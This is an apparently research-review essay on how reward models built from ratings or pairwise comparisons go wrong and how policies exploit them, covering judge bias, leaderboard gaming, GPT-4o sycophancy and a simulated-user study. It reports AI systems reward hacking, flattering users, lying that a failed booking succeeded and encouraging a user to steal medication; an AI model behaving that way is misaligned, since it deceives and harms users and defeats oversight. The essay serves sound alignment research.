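Judgements that form a cycle plainly contradict each other, but a reward model trained on them cannot reproduce the cycle. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a little to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and would end up with the original answer and less money. A policy cannot exploit a reward model in this way, because the model gives each answer a single number, and no series of changes can raise that number at every step and return to the original answer.

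A policy can exploit any gap between the reward model's score and the quality that developers want. Inconsistent judgements therefore cause harm by making the score wrong, and the kind of error depends on what the model learns from the data under each loss function.

### What the fitted numbers recover

With enough ratings, a reward model trained with squared error learns the average rating, just as it would learn the average price from the pooled prices for Hsee's dishes. That average includes any distortion that most annotators share.

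Comparisons are harder to summarise. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that n answers have n(n − 1)/2 separate win rates, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers to match them. Ten answers, for example, have 45 win rates and nine free numbers. If no set of scores fits all the win rates, training settles on the closest set. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) says the estimates move towards "the best transitive approximation", which is in effect the nearest pattern of judgements that a single ordering could have produced.

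Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe which ordering this is. They assume unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give any answer any score. The proof has four steps:

1. At the best fit, a small change to any one answer's score no longer reduces the loss.
2. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this happens when the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Both averages are taken over the answers that developers sampled for comparison.
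3. With the other scores fixed, an answer's predicted average win rate rises with its own score.
4. The answer with the higher actual average win rate therefore gets the higher score.

This is the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule from the 18th century. It can put an answer first even though a majority prefers another one. Suppose developers sample three answers equally often, and count an answer's comparison with itself as a tie:

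| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 55% | 53% |
| B | 45% | 50% | 95% | 63% |
| C | 45% | 5% | 50% | 33% |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, and there is no cycle. However, the win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity, which requires A to beat C at least 95% of the time. B gets the highest fitted reward because it beats C so heavily.

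B's lead depends on how often C appears. If C makes up less than a ninth of the sampled answers, A comes first instead, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that a reward model implicitly compares each answer with those in its training data. Near-duplicates can have the same effect. A language model may write the same weak answer in twenty slightly different ways, and each version adds to the lead of whichever answer beats it most easily.

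Developers who reduce several annotators' choices to a majority verdict before training get a different ranking. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, which puts A first. This is not obviously better. Average win rates favour answers that few people strongly object to, though critics of the Borda count say such answers can be bland.

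### Where a shared distortion sends the policy

A small difference in what annotators notice can produce a large difference in what a policy learns. Suppose that only accuracy and polish affect the judgements. In separate evaluation, annotators can easily see polish but have trouble judging accuracy, so the fitted reward is

reward = 0.2 × accuracy + 0.8 × polish

In joint evaluation, a second answer makes errors easier to spot, and the fitted reward is

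reward = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × polish

The policy has one unit of effort to divide between polish and accuracy, and each unit raises the chosen quality by one. Under the first reward, putting all the effort into polish earns 0.8, splitting it evenly earns 0.5, and putting it all into accuracy earns 0.2. The best policy therefore puts no effort into accuracy, even though the annotators gave it some weight. Under the second reward, the best policy puts all its effort into accuracy and earns 0.6.

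More data from the same protocol changes neither result. A small set of separate ratings might give estimated weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and a million ratings would bring them closer to 0.2 and 0.8, but polish would have the larger weight in both cases.

The all-or-nothing outcome depends on effort always being equally productive. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort put into it, the best policy puts 94% of its effort into polish under the first reward and 31% under the second. The weights are invented and rest on the assumption that evaluability works for model answers as it did for Hsee's dictionaries. If a side-by-side view exaggerates a difference that users would never notice, the joint reward will lead the policy to put effort into the wrong quality.

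The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the effect of small reward differences, but only if it is strong. Halpern and colleagues give a formula for the ideal policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If two answers are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1, the policy gives the higher-scoring one 52.5% of the time when τ = 1 and 99.3% of the time when τ = 0.02. A small error in the reward can therefore determine which answer the policy nearly always gives when the penalty is weak.

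### Ceilings and unevenly assigned raters

In the earlier example of a ceiling effect, a quality gap of 0.6 between two good answers became a score gap of 0.15, but the reward model's errors do not shrink with the gap. If each predicted score is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.2, the better answer gets the higher reward 98% of the time when the gap is 0.6, but only 70% of the time when it is 0.15.

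The problem can grow during training, because an improving policy produces more answers near the ceiling. Some training methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. This makes the small gaps count again, but it enlarges the errors by the same factor.

*Think Before You Score* (Bai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem for edited images. Two images may both follow the instruction and get similar high scores, even though one edit looks more natural. In one training run with an existing reward model, the spread of rewards among images made for the same request fell by 50.5% over 300 steps, compared with 14.9% in a run with the paper's own reward model. The two runs still produced almost equally good image editors, so the narrower spread did little visible damage. The spread may also have narrowed partly because the images themselves became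 more alike.

Rater offsets cause a different problem if developers send questions to specialists instead of assigning raters at random. Suppose doctors score all the medical answers and are one point stricter than the people who score everything else. Medical answers also contain more warnings. A reward model trained on these scores may learn that warnings lower an answer's score, and the policy may then leave warnings out, even where they matter.

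The doctors' strictness would cancel in a comparison, and it also cancels if developers train on differences between scores:

loss = average of ((score of A − score of B) − (predicted A − predicted B))²

Here A and B answer the same question. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared this loss on differences with ordinary squared error in *Pointwise or Pairwise*. They assumed that each question adds some arbitrary amount to the scores of all its answers, as a strict doctor would. For ordinary squared error, their upper bound on the reward model's error includes a term for this distortion that does not shrink with more data. The bound for the loss on differences has no such term. They also constructed a case in which training on differences leads to a good policy and training with ordinary squared error does not.

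Subtracting scores makes the estimates noisier, however, if the two answers to each question are much alike, because the difference between them then provides little information about which features matter. Lee and colleagues prove that neither loss is always better for linear reward models. Ordinary squared error can work better when the offsets are small, and differences can work better when they are large. Subtraction also doesn't correct for a rater's leniency if the two answers went to different raters, for example because one lenient team scored everything that a particular model wrote.

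### Choosing the highest score

Even purely random errors become a bias once a system selects for high reward. An answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it, and the highest-scoring answer among many has usually benefited from both.

Suppose the answers to a question vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Both are normally distributed, and the average answer has quality 0. Best-of-n then gives these results:

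| Answers sampled | Average reward of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Half of the apparent improvement is error, even though the reward model overestimates answers no more often than it underestimates them. Quality still rises with every increase in n, so random error doesn't make the answers worse in this example. More data also helps. If it halved the error, the best of 64 answers would have an average reward of 2.6 and an average quality of 2.1.

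A distortion that annotators share does not shrink like this. If they give polish too much weight, sampling more answers and choosing the one with the highest reward produces more polished answers. When polish comes at the expense of accuracy, the chosen answers can get worse as their reward rises.

A second reward model can expose an overestimate if its errors are independent of the first model's. In the table, it would give the best of 64 answers an average reward of 1.7 instead of 3.3. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a related check in a production chat system. Its developers train the policy on scores from a model that takes one answer as input, then measure progress with both that model and one that takes two answers together. They say this helps limit exploitation of the reward. But both models are trained on human preferences, so the check is likely to miss any bias the annotators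 share.

### A cycle becomes a tie

Suppose answer A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. Every answer has an average win rate of 50%, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. Its loss is 0.69 per comparison, the lowest possible with one score per answer. A model that could represent the cycle would reach 0.61.

With unlimited data, this reward would not favour any of the three answers, but real data would not produce an exact tie. Suppose developers collect 100 comparisons of each pair, and A happens to beat B 73 times instead of 70. The fitted score for A is then about 0.04 higher than C's and 0.08 higher than B's. If the three answers were equally likely at the start and τ is 0.01, the trained policy gives A 98% of the time, even though 70% of annotators prefer C to A. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy,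 Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of tie-breaking "entirely arbitrary", because it depends on noise in the data.

An uneven cycle produces a definite ranking. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%, the average win rates are 65% for A, 50% for C and 35% for B, so the reward model ranks A first. More data will not change that, even though most annotators would still choose C over A.

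Some models can represent cycles, but they are harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander prove that no such model can have a concave log-likelihood, the property that guarantees a simple uphill search will find the best fit. This matters most for small statistical models, because reward models built from neural networks lack that guarantee anyway.

### When the reward depends on the opponent

Developers can also skip the single score and use a pairwise judge as the reward, so that an answer earns reward by beating another answer. This keeps any cycles in the judgements. In the 70% cycle, A is the best reply to a policy that always gives B, C is the best reply to A, and B is the best reply to C. If developers repeatedly train the policy to beat its previous version, each new version can beat the last 70% of the time, but after three rounds the policy is back where it started.

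Munos and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two policies. They look for the policy whose lowest win rate against any rival is as high as possible:

choose the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

When both players use such a policy, neither can gain by switching, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. In the 70% cycle, the solution is to give each answer one-third of the time. Against a rival that always gives A, this mixture ties when it also gives A, wins 30% of the time with B and wins 70% with C:

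(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5

The same calculation applies to B and C, so no alternative beats the mixture more than half the time. A policy that always gave A would lose to C 70% of the time.

In the uneven cycle, the equilibrium gives C two-thirds of the time and A and B one-sixth each, whereas the Bradley–Terry reward favours A. The two methods can differ even without a cycle. In the earlier table where A narrowly beats both rivals, the equilibrium always gives A, however often C appears in the data. Munos and colleagues add that the equilibrium changes gradually as the mix of annotators changes, while a policy trained on a reward model can switch abruptly from one answer to another.

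Nash-MD, one of several methods for approaching the equilibrium, has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the starting model. Munos and colleagues, who introduced the method, prove that the latest version of the policy approaches the equilibrium of a game that also penalises movement away from the starting model, provided that training can set each answer's probability freely. Ordinary self-play may circle around the equilibrium instead.

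Swamy and colleagues' method, self-play preference optimisation, samples several answers from the current policy, has a judge compare them, and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. They prove that the average of the successive policies approaches the equilibrium. In a simulated control task that combined groups with conflicting preferences, training on a reward model always settled on one fixed behaviour, while their method found the mixture. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) seeks the same solution for language models.

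Evidence from language models is less clear. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and used a larger language model to compare the summaries. The best version of Nash-MD beat a model trained on an ordinary reward 59.8% of the time, while plain self-play won 48.9%. They warn that the comparison is unfair because the two approaches relied on different learned models of human preference. The experiment also does not show that cycles caused the difference.

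Game-theoretic methods can handle cycles, but they do not correct a bias that the judge applies consistently. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, the equilibrium is to give the longest answer available. Nor is a mixture of answers always desirable when there is a cycle. If the cycle arises because three groups want different things, giving each group its favourite a third of the time may be a reasonable compromise, but if the judge is confused about a fact, the mixture gives wrong answers some of the time.

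*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) summarises the more general result that no smooth, learnable way of turning pairwise preferences into a game can guarantee that the game's equilibrium is the policy developers want, even when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model.

### Learning from pairs, scoring one at a time

Pairwise judges also require a lot of computation during training, since comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons. Developers can reduce this by comparing each answer with only a few others, but an answer's reward then depends partly on which others it happened to be compared with.

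Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, avoid both problems by training a single-answer scorer on comparisons. The scorer is a language model that reads one answer, writes a critique and gives a score. Training uses pairs of answers that people have already compared:

1. The scorer judges each answer in the pair four times, without seeing the other answer.
2. A score for the preferred answer counts as correct if it is above the average score of the rejected answer. When annotators strongly preferred the winner, it has to be above that average by a margin.
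3. A score for the rejected answer counts as correct if it is below the preferred answer's average, with the same margin.
4. Training makes correct scores, and the critiques that lead to them, more likely.

The scorer averaged 77.1% accuracy on two benchmarks, close to the 77.7% of a pairwise judge trained on the same data. An ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached 71.6%. When Song and colleagues used the scorer to train a policy, it needed eight judgements per question, while one pairwise judge needed 32. Judging took 210 seconds per training step, compared with 560 for another pairwise judge. Training the scorer took 22 hours longer, but training the policy took 61 hours less.

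Single scores still tied in 8.2% of pairs. Averaging eight scores for each answer reduced ties to 0.47% and raised accuracy on a wider set of four benchmarks from 77.2% to 81.4%, but took eight times as much compute.

Learning scores from comparisons can also distort the gaps between them. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between two scores widens, even after the order is right, and a pair with only one verdict has no conflicting verdict to limit the gap. When Song and colleagues rewarded their scorer for wider gaps, the scores moved to the extremes and training collapsed. Bai and colleagues saw the same polarisation.

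Both groups solved the problem by giving no extra reward once the gap between scores is wide enough. This keeps the scores stable, but a vital improvement and a merely clear one can end up with the same gap. The objection that choices show which option is better, but not by how much, therefore still applies.

Bai and colleagues used ratings to supply part of the missing information. They first trained their scorer on about 48,000 examples with numerical scores, which experts had checked, and then on about 4,000 preference pairs. The second stage raised accuracy on one benchmark from 65.8% to 67.9% for generated images and from 53.0% to 58.2% for edited ones.

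Single-answer judgements can also preserve detail that a pairwise verdict discards. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers judges that check an answer against a list of criteria. Developers can work out which of two answers wins by adding up the criteria each one meets, but they cannot tell from the winner alone which criteria it met. A pairwise verdict does not show, for example, that the winning answer reached the right result by faulty reasoning. However, people comparing the answers side by side might choose a different winner from the checklist's, especially if the list omits something that only a comparison would reveal.

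Giving a reward model both items at once can still improve its accuracy. *ReinDriveGen* (2026), a study of generated driving scenes, compared two reward models trained on preferences between images of vehicles. The model that took both images as input predicted 95% of the test preferences correctly, and the one that scored each image separately predicted 91%.

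## Whether trained models exploit the flaws of each method

A reward model may overvalue a confident tone even if no policy has learned to sound confident. To show exploitation, researchers need a model trained or selected using the judgements whose answers scored higher without getting better. To attribute the exploitation to the protocol, they also need a second model that differs only in whether its judges rated answers singly or compared them in pairs. Few studies meet both conditions, and the clearest contrast between the protocols comes from an experiment that trained no policy.

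### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether distractor features sway LLM judges more when they compare answers than when they score them singly. They used four open models as judges. For comparisons, each judge saw a pair in both orders and could declare a tie, and the researchers combined the two results. For ratings, the judge scored each answer alone from 1 to 7. The main test had four steps:

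1. Take two answers to a question from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with answers from six language models.
2. Record which answer the judge prefers.
3. Have another model, o3-mini, rewrite the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes.
4. Judge the pair again, and count a flip if the rewritten answer now wins.

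The table shows how often the preference flipped, first when the judge scored answers singly and then when it compared them:

| Judge | Assertive | Wordy | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.5% / 33.3% | 8.0% / 31.0% | 10.5% / 34.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0% / 42.5% | 12.0% / 39.0% | 7.5% / 32.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 11.0% / 41.0% | 9.0% / 35.5% | 10.5% / 37.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.5% / 25.5% | 8.0% / 35.2% | 10.2% / 36.0% |

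On average, about 35% of comparisons flipped, compared with 9% of preferences based on scores. The gap appears for every judge and every style, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the flips is less certain. Averaged over the judges, the three styles flipped almost the same share of comparisons (35.5%, 35.2% and 34.9%), although flattery and dense academic prose have little in common. o3-mini rewrote the answers in all three styles. It is a stronger model than those that wrote the originals, and it may have made the answers clearer despite its instructions. If so, some of the flips were reasonable. The experiment didn't include a neutral rewrite in the original tone, which would have shown how many flips come from rewriting alone.

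Another test avoids this problem by using a criterion that a program can check. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 400 prompts that each contained three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs, and told the judges to assess only whether an answer followed the rules. When both answers followed all of them and one had a distractor feature, the correct verdict was a tie. Single scores tied in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge, while comparisons tied in only 2–7%.

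They also paired an answer that followed every rule with one that broke one, two or three of them. The judges usually identified the better answer under both protocols. When the researchers made the rule-breaking answer more assertive, the two larger judges became much less accurate at comparing, particularly if the answer broke only one or two rules, but their accuracy at scoring hardly changed. This is the best evidence in the study against comparison, because the judges preferred an answer that was definitely worse by the stated criterion.

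### What a tie can hide

The tie rates and flip rates are harder to interpret because a coarse scale can hide a bias without removing it. Suppose a confident tone adds 0.3 points to the judge's impression of an answer, and the judge has no other noise. If two answers are otherwise equal, the confident one wins every comparison. If the judge instead rates each answer separately and rounds its impression to a whole number, the extra 0.3 points change the rating only when they push the impression past a rounding boundary, which happens about 30% of the time.

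A reward model trained on those ratings would still learn the whole bias. Three answers in ten gain a full point, so the average score of confident answers rises by 0.3, and a policy can gain that 0.3 on every question. A low flip rate in single verdicts therefore does not show that training on the scores would be safe. The average change in score after a rewrite would be a better guide.

An answer that already scores 7, the top of the scale, is an exception because it cannot gain anything by sounding confident. This ceiling may explain many of the ties in the formatting test, where both answers followed every rule. Neither the ceiling nor rounding can easily explain the results of the test with broken rules, where the comparisons put the two answers in the wrong order but the scores ordered them correctly.

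Tripathi and colleagues then asked whether a developer could use assertiveness to climb a leaderboard. They ranked the six models in MT-Bench from pairwise verdicts and, separately, from single scores converted into wins and losses. They then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and ranked the models again. GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B rose considerably in the pairwise ranking, while the changes in the single-score ranking were smaller.

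But single scores placed GPT-4, the most capable of the six models, in the bottom three. That ranking is poor, however stable it is. Distractors would never affect the scores of a judge that gave every answer a 5, so resistance to distractors is useful only if the judge can also tell good answers from bad ones.

The leaderboard test shows a weakness that a policy could exploit, but the researchers chose the feature and added it themselves. A policy in training has to find features by trial and error, and it will learn whichever increases its reward most. That feature might not be an assertive tone, and under single scores it might be one that nobody tested. The judges were also older open models, so the results don't show how people, or the best current judges, would respond.

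### Human votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, collects pairwise judgements from people. A visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes to give each AI model a score. AI companies advertise their scores, so they have a reason to produce answers that win votes.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LMArena. Interconnects' *Llama 4* pointed out that the score belonged to "an experimental chat version", not the model that Meta released. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025), and published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers. The Decoder (2025) reported that the experimental version consistently wrote longer and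 more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons.

The experimental version ranked second, but fell to fifth when LMArena adjusted for features such as length and formatting. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd. The fall to fifth is the better estimate of how much style contributed, because it concerns the same model and the same kind of votes, while the released version may differ in much more than style. The Decoder also notes that score differences between models are often marginal, so a small change can move a model many places. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied that the company had trained its models on test sets and attributed their uneven performance elsewhere to early technical problems.

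Meta optimised a model for human preference, and the model gained rank on Arena partly through its style. It is unclear whether Meta trained it on Arena votes, on other comparisons or on examples in a livelier style. Nobody asked visitors to rate the same answers one at a time. People who like emoticons might have given a higher score to answers that used them, even without seeing a plainer answer alongside.

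In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) described another way to gain rank, without training. They found that Meta had tested 27 private versions of its models on the site before the Llama 4 release. A company that publishes only the best score from many versions benefits from the luck in the votes, just as best-of-n benefits from errors in a reward model. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they tried the method themselves. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

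LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error. They did, but this does not answer the objection, because picking the highest score tends to pick one that is too high by chance. If the margins are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, so the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 roughly 20 points too high.

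The size of the advantage on the real site is disputed. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how widely the versions vary. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive.

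Whichever estimate is right, the advantage comes from testing many versions and publishing the best score. A company that did this with 27 versions and average star ratings would gain in the same way. Pairwise voting adds to the advantage only if it makes the scores noisier than ratings would for the same number of judgements.

Singh and colleagues also trained models on data from the site. They took a model with 7 billion parameters and fine-tuned three copies, varying only the share of training examples drawn from Arena conversations. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o comparing each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

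| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

They conclude that the gain is specific to the Arena and may reflect overfitting, where a model learns the peculiarities of a test rather than a general skill. The flat MMLU results are weak support for this, because a model can get much better at answering open-ended questions without knowing more facts. The copies also learned by imitating examples, not by earning rewards for winning votes. And as LMArena points out, a language model judged the answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would win more votes from humans.

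### The GPT-4o update

The best-known failure involving single-item feedback also dates from April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. The release began on Thursday 24 April. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

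ChatGPT users can give an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, normally after reading only that answer. OpenAI says the update added a reward based on this feedback. It believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and so probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

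Besides the feedback from thumbs, the update included new ways of using ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Feedback from thumbs was also not entirely new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account, describes it as one of the signals the company uses to teach its models, and says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in this update.

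OpenAI trained a policy on single-item feedback from real users (thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings), and the result was worse by the company's own standards. But OpenAI has not published a test in which it removed only the new reward, so nobody can say how much of the change the ratings caused.

Side-by-side comparisons did not prevent the release. Before launching an update, OpenAI gives it to a small number of users and measures their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and their patterns of use. These tests suggested that users liked the new model, and the company launched it even though some expert testers had said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI does not give separate results for the side-by-side preferences, but they were evidently not negative enough to outweigh the other measures. A user who enjoys praise may choose a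 flattering answer over a franker one even when she can see both.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the same risk under controlled conditions, with language models in the role of users. Their simulated users talked to a chatbot about four kinds of task: personal problems such as addiction, bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. Training proceeded in rounds:

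1. The chatbot, at first an ordinary version of Llama 3 8B with safety training, holds 160 conversations for each environment.
2. A language model takes the user's point of view and rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, which is ten of each.
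4. Training makes the replies in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. The next round begins with the updated chatbot.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking task, the software always returned an error, which the user could not see. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In conversations about addiction or theft, the chatbot learned to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. In one, it advised a pharmacist with a gambling habit on how to take medication from her workplace and sell it without anyone noticing.

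In most real populations, only some users would reward such replies, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy task with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% were willing to reward harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Even when the only difference between the groups was their favourite colour, it learned to encourage users who liked red and not those who liked blue. It made more mistakes when half the users were vulnerable and the opening messages were identical, because it could tell the groups apart only from their later replies. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with the others.

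The experiment counts only the top 6.25% of conversations as positive, which may help explain why 2% of users is enough. If every vulnerable user gave a harmful reply the highest rating, that 2% would supply 32% of the positive examples (2/6.25). Real thumbs ratings could have a similar effect, since users who feel strongly are more likely to click. This distortion comes from who responds, so it would remain if the same few users volunteered comparisons instead.

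Common safeguards worked poorly. Mixing in data from two collections of safety judgements had little effect, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. Those judgements were originally pairwise comparisons, which the researchers split into good and bad examples. Having GPT-4o-mini remove problematic conversations often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot learned a subtler behavior. It tried to talk users out of booking, for instance by mentioning the weather in New York, instead of lying about the booking. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity usually changed little, and they didn't change at all when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

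These experiments show that a policy can exploit single-item feedback to an extreme degree, but not that such feedback is worse than comparison, because they include no training on simulated comparisons. Williams and colleagues expect the same result under any training method because they consider imperfect feedback the root cause. The users were also simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that a booking tool that always fails is unrealistic.

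Showing users two answers side by side would probably help with some of the behaviours but not others. A user who saw one reply reporting a successful booking and another reporting an error would have reason to check. But a user who wants permission to gamble could see the encouragement next to the warning and still choose the encouragement.

### Users and annotators

The cases differ in so many respects that they can't be used to rank the protocols:

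| Case | Who judged | Answers in view | Use of the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten MT-Bench answers | Four LLM judges | One or two | None in training |
| Experimental Llama 4 | Website visitors | Two | Meta optimised for human preference, by an unknown method |
| Private versions on the Arena | Website visitors | Two | Companies selected the best score |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | One | OpenAI trained on them, along with other rewards |
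| Simulated users | Language models | One | Researchers trained on them |

Both cases of training on single-item feedback used feedback from real or simulated users. Paid annotators have instructions, often a checklist, and no stake in the answer. Users have a problem to solve, may want comfort more than accuracy, and choose whether to give feedback. Having paid annotators rate answers one at a time, or users compare two answers, would help separate the effect of users' motives from the effect of seeing only one answer.

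Williams and colleagues also point out that a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. In a conversation with a user, it can learn what works on that particular person. This is true whether the user rates single answers or compares them, and it also applies to annotators who hold the conversations themselves.

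The Arena cases don't isolate the effect of the feedback method either. Visitors to the site compare answers, but they are also unpaid volunteers without guidelines, so their liking for emoticons and long lists could come from the side-by-side display, the lack of instructions or ordinary taste. To separate these effects, a company could randomly assign similar users to rate single answers with a thumbs up or down or to choose between two answers, train one model on each set of judgements and have experts assess both models for sycophancy. OpenAI already collects both kinds of feedback.

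### Training under both protocols

Some recent experiments train policies with language models as judges, and a few use both ratings and pairwise comparisons. Bansal and colleagues' earlier best-of-64 test compared the two protocols by selecting answers, mostly without further training. Each reward model did better under its own protocol.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used mathematics problems, for which they could check every final answer. Reward hacking is their term for a policy exploiting errors in its judge, and RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the basic version, the judge gave the simplest form of single-item feedback, a thumbs up or down on whether one solution's final answer was correct. It judged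 each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts, so six out of eight gave a reward of 0.75.

The policy exploited the reward based on the judge's single verdicts. As training went on, the reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The main experiment compared this reward with a form of debate rather than with pairwise comparison, so it does not show whether pairwise comparison would be safer.

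On mathematics problems, pairwise comparisons might even be easier to exploit than single-item ratings. Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to a hard problem and all are wrong. An accurate judge of single solutions gives each one a 0, and the policy learns nothing. A judge comparing two of them must pick a winner, and if it picks the more persuasive one, the policy is rewarded for persuasive mistakes. Single-item ratings would not have this advantage with essays or advice, where answers are seldom simply right or wrong.

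In the debate, the same policy also acted as a critic, arguing that the solution was wrong before the judge decided. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer. The policy's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when a program checked the answers. But in early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. More text gives a judge more information, but it also gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved the problem.

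*Pref-GRPO* (2025) compared single scores with pairwise preferences in image generation. It first trained an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, on the scores of two reward models that judge one image at a time. The scores rose quickly, but the images drifted towards an unnaturally dark style and their quality fell. When the reward came from pairwise preferences instead, the generator kept its original style and did not deteriorate in the same way during long training.

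The paper's explanation depends on how the training method, GRPO, uses rewards. For each image, it calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

where the group consists of images made for the same prompt. Suppose three images score 8.0 and a fourth scores 8.1. The fourth gets an advantage of 1.73. If it had scored 9 and the others 2, its advantage would also have been 1.73. A meaningless difference of a tenth of a point can therefore have as much influence as a large one. The paper found that single scores bunched closely together, and that the reward model with the more tightly bunched scores led to reward hacking sooner. Pairwise preferences produced rewards that were more spread out.

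Wider spread helps only if the preferences reflect real differences. Tripathi and colleagues criticised comparison for the same tendency to produce winners, because their judges picked one even when two answers were equally good. If a pairwise judge consistently prefers the more saturated of two equally good pictures, the win rates will be widely spread and the policy will learn to saturate its pictures. *Pref-GRPO* shows that this did not visibly happen with its judge. The experiment also changed the judge along with the protocol, since a model that compares two images judges differently from one that scores a single image.

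*To Reason or to Fabricate* (2026) likewise reports poor results from training on single scores, but the cause appears to be noise, not exploitation. The small language models that served as judges performed close to chance when they scored one piece of reasoning at a time, and a policy can't learn much from such scores. The judges were more reliable when they compared several pieces. Bai and colleagues nevertheless chose single scores for training their policy, partly because the same pair of images can produce contradictory rewards if the verdict changes when the images swap places.

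Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies under both protocols on general requests. They used a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality, trained smaller judges on its labels, and used those judges to provide the rewards. In the main experiments, the judges scored single answers from 0 to 9, some immediately and others after reasoning.

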